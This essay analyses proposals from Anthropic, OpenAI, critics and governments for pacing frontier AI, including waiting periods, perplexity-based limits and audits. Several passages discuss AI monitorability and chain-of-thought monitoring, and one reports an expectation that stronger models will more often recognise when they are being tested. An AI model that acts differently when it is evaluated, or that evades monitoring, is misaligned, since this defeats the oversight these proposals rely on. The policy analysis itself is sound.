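Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would use the time to run their laboratories more carefully, improve alignment, study what happens inside models and test them for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

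This is a good reason to put more people on safety research, but it supports a halt about as well as a slowdown, because researchers still have so much to learn from existing models that they don't yet need stronger ones. Amodei's reasons for continuing to build are more about the benefits of AI and about China.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with principles for a law that would bind only the leading companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles:

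- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
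- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- Regulators could block models that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

The waiting period is the most original of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it would keep AI-driven research from feeding on itself too quickly and give people time to study each new model. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Of the company proposals, this one comes closest to putting safety research first, because safety work would be exempt. Alignment researchers could use the best model two or three months before the people building its successor could.

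The exemption would be hard to enforce, because alignment work often also makes models more useful. For example, an engineer might use the new model to write tests of whether an AI follows instructions, and the company might then train its next model on those tests. An evaluator inside the company might notice this, but an inspector counting chips would not.

Eli Lifland (2026), who co-wrote Plan A, estimates how much time the rule would gain in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. In his median forecast, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are very uncertain.

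A cruder calculation gives a much longer delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei hopes for. But this total holds only if development stops during each wait. A company could keep building the next model with the help of the previous one, which would make the real delay shorter.

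Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds and would leave them to an agency. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is easier to check because inspectors can measure computing power without arguing about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. But officials would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved, as they would with MIRI's training caps.

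The audits might also be weaker than they sound. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports them but can't see how to write a rule for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He adds that the embedded evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which relies on those evaluators to check whether companies are keeping their other promises.

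### OpenAI's moving limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable.

This is stricter in one respect than MIRI's draft, which would let states build superintelligence once they had solved alignment and met the other conditions. Altman and Brockman would limit how intelligent even a perfectly aligned AI could be, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. Society would decide where to set that limit, though they don't say which body would make the decision.

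They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Developers could keep making progress between thresholds, but the delay at each one would last until they had the safeguards, so it could be anything from zero to permanent. Whether the proposal aims at delay or at research therefore depends on where the thresholds are and how hard the conditions are to meet.

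Altman and Brockman's condition for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors', shows why they chose it. Such a condition would reward a company for research that made its models easier to monitor, by letting it move on sooner.

### Measuring intelligence by prediction

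A threshold needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text by predicting each next token. Suppose a model reads *N* tokens of text it has never seen, and gives the correct ones probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*_N. Its log-perplexity is

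*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The table's middle column converts these scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

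| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Models transformed fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began to solve open mathematical problems one after another |
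| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | No model yet; Pachocki expects major new abilities but can't say which |

Small changes in the score have thus come with large changes in what models can do, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects that between 0.68 and 0.70, the main current methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will more often realise that they are being tested. He also thinks AI could produce many better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, too quickly for alignment and monitoring work to keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought.

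Perplexity has an advantage over training compute, because gains from a more efficient training method show up directly in the score. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes a similar point in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but is not sure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing. Developers can also follow the score during a training run and stop when it reaches the limit.

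Pachocki admits that the score has four weaknesses. Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody can predict text perfectly, so the score has an unknown floor. As models approach it, ever smaller improvements in the score will mean ever larger gains in ability.

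The omission of later training may be the most damaging of these problems. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years of rapid progress separate them. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop a little past GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Any agreement based on perplexity would need other tests to catch such gains.

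A limit would also give companies a reason to make their scores worse, whereas now they gain nothing by appearing less capable. A laboratory might leave code out of pretraining so that its model scores badly on a test made of code, then teach the model to program. Inspectors would need secret test texts of many kinds, and probably access to the training data.

Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that scores from different laboratories can't be compared directly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki has not proposed a value or date for the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters also found no account of how anyone would measure the milestone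 or who would verify it.

### The companies' own pauses

Both companies have also slowed some of their own work. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Altman and Brockman now say the pause had "a real competitive cost", but don't say how long it lasted or name any test the company had to pass before restarting.

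Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and now requires especially sensitive training to run on computers that few people can use. Diario TI reports that it also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Much of this work is ordinary security that the company could have done at any time if it had been willing to assign the staff.

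Anthropic is also trying out a shorter version of its proposed waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Lifland is less critical. He expects that keeping up the 14-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do most office work by about four.

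By contrast, he estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, though his model may slightly understate the effect. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run will start later but use better methods. Six weeks is a much bigger loss for Anthropic's business, because its American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind.

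Neither company has said publicly what result would determine when it restarts. Anthropic could have promised, for instance, to wait until outside hackers had tried for a month to steal the weights and failed. Instead, its own managers will judge whether they have done enough, and they face strong pressure to say yes because Anthropic went public in November. Both companies kept releasing frontier models while calling for restraint, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

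Even so, the pauses show that a leading company can redirect many engineers to safety work within a few months. They are weak evidence about whether a company would wait a year if its tests kept failing.

### What governments have agreed

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Altman says the companies also agreed to establish safety standards, and he hopes they will discuss perplexity as part of that work. The accord therefore aims mainly at supervision. An auditor might find that a company was ignoring its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company wait.

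Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because a single company that broke them could endanger the public (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). He wants Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and have a bill to ban superintelligence (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

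When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a dialogue. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. By December, the two governments had not agreed to limit development.

The incident channel covers part of the second of MIRI's six stages, though not the warnings before major training runs. It could be very useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack. But it does not limit what either country can build.

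### The fear of losing to China

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down when Amodei first proposed it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has also argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up.

Amodei shares the fear but thinks that the United States can be somewhat cautious if it keeps China behind. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, and make it harder to copy American models. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to curb China's development and protect an American monopoly. That reaction was predictable, because Beijing, like Moscow in 1946, would have to accept limits while its rival was ahead. In this case, the rival would also be trying to widen the gap.

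How much the United States could do alone depends on its lead. Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months falls within that range. The 3.5 to 5 months Lifland expects from a waiting period would fit within such a lead, but the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would mostly not fit unless export controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too.

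Lifland therefore thinks that international coordination is probably necessary. He would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown or shutdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it had to. thezvi thinks China is further than Amodei believes from being able to advance the frontier by itself. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, since a refusal would mean that Amodei's objection is about more than China.

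Some critics of slowing down worry more about regulators than about China. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. That risk is real, although a law that applied only to frontier companies would initially exempt most of their smaller competitors.

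Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, answers the claim that China could not be trusted to keep an agreement by arguing that a pact can work without trust. The Cold War offers some support for this. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and because they distrusted each other, each stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other's country. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

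Those inspectors had missiles to look for, but some forms of pacing would leave inspectors much less to look for. To enforce a 60-day waiting period in China, an inspector would have to know what a model inside a Chinese laboratory was working on. Beijing would have to give foreigners the kind of access that American companies have been slow to give American evaluators.
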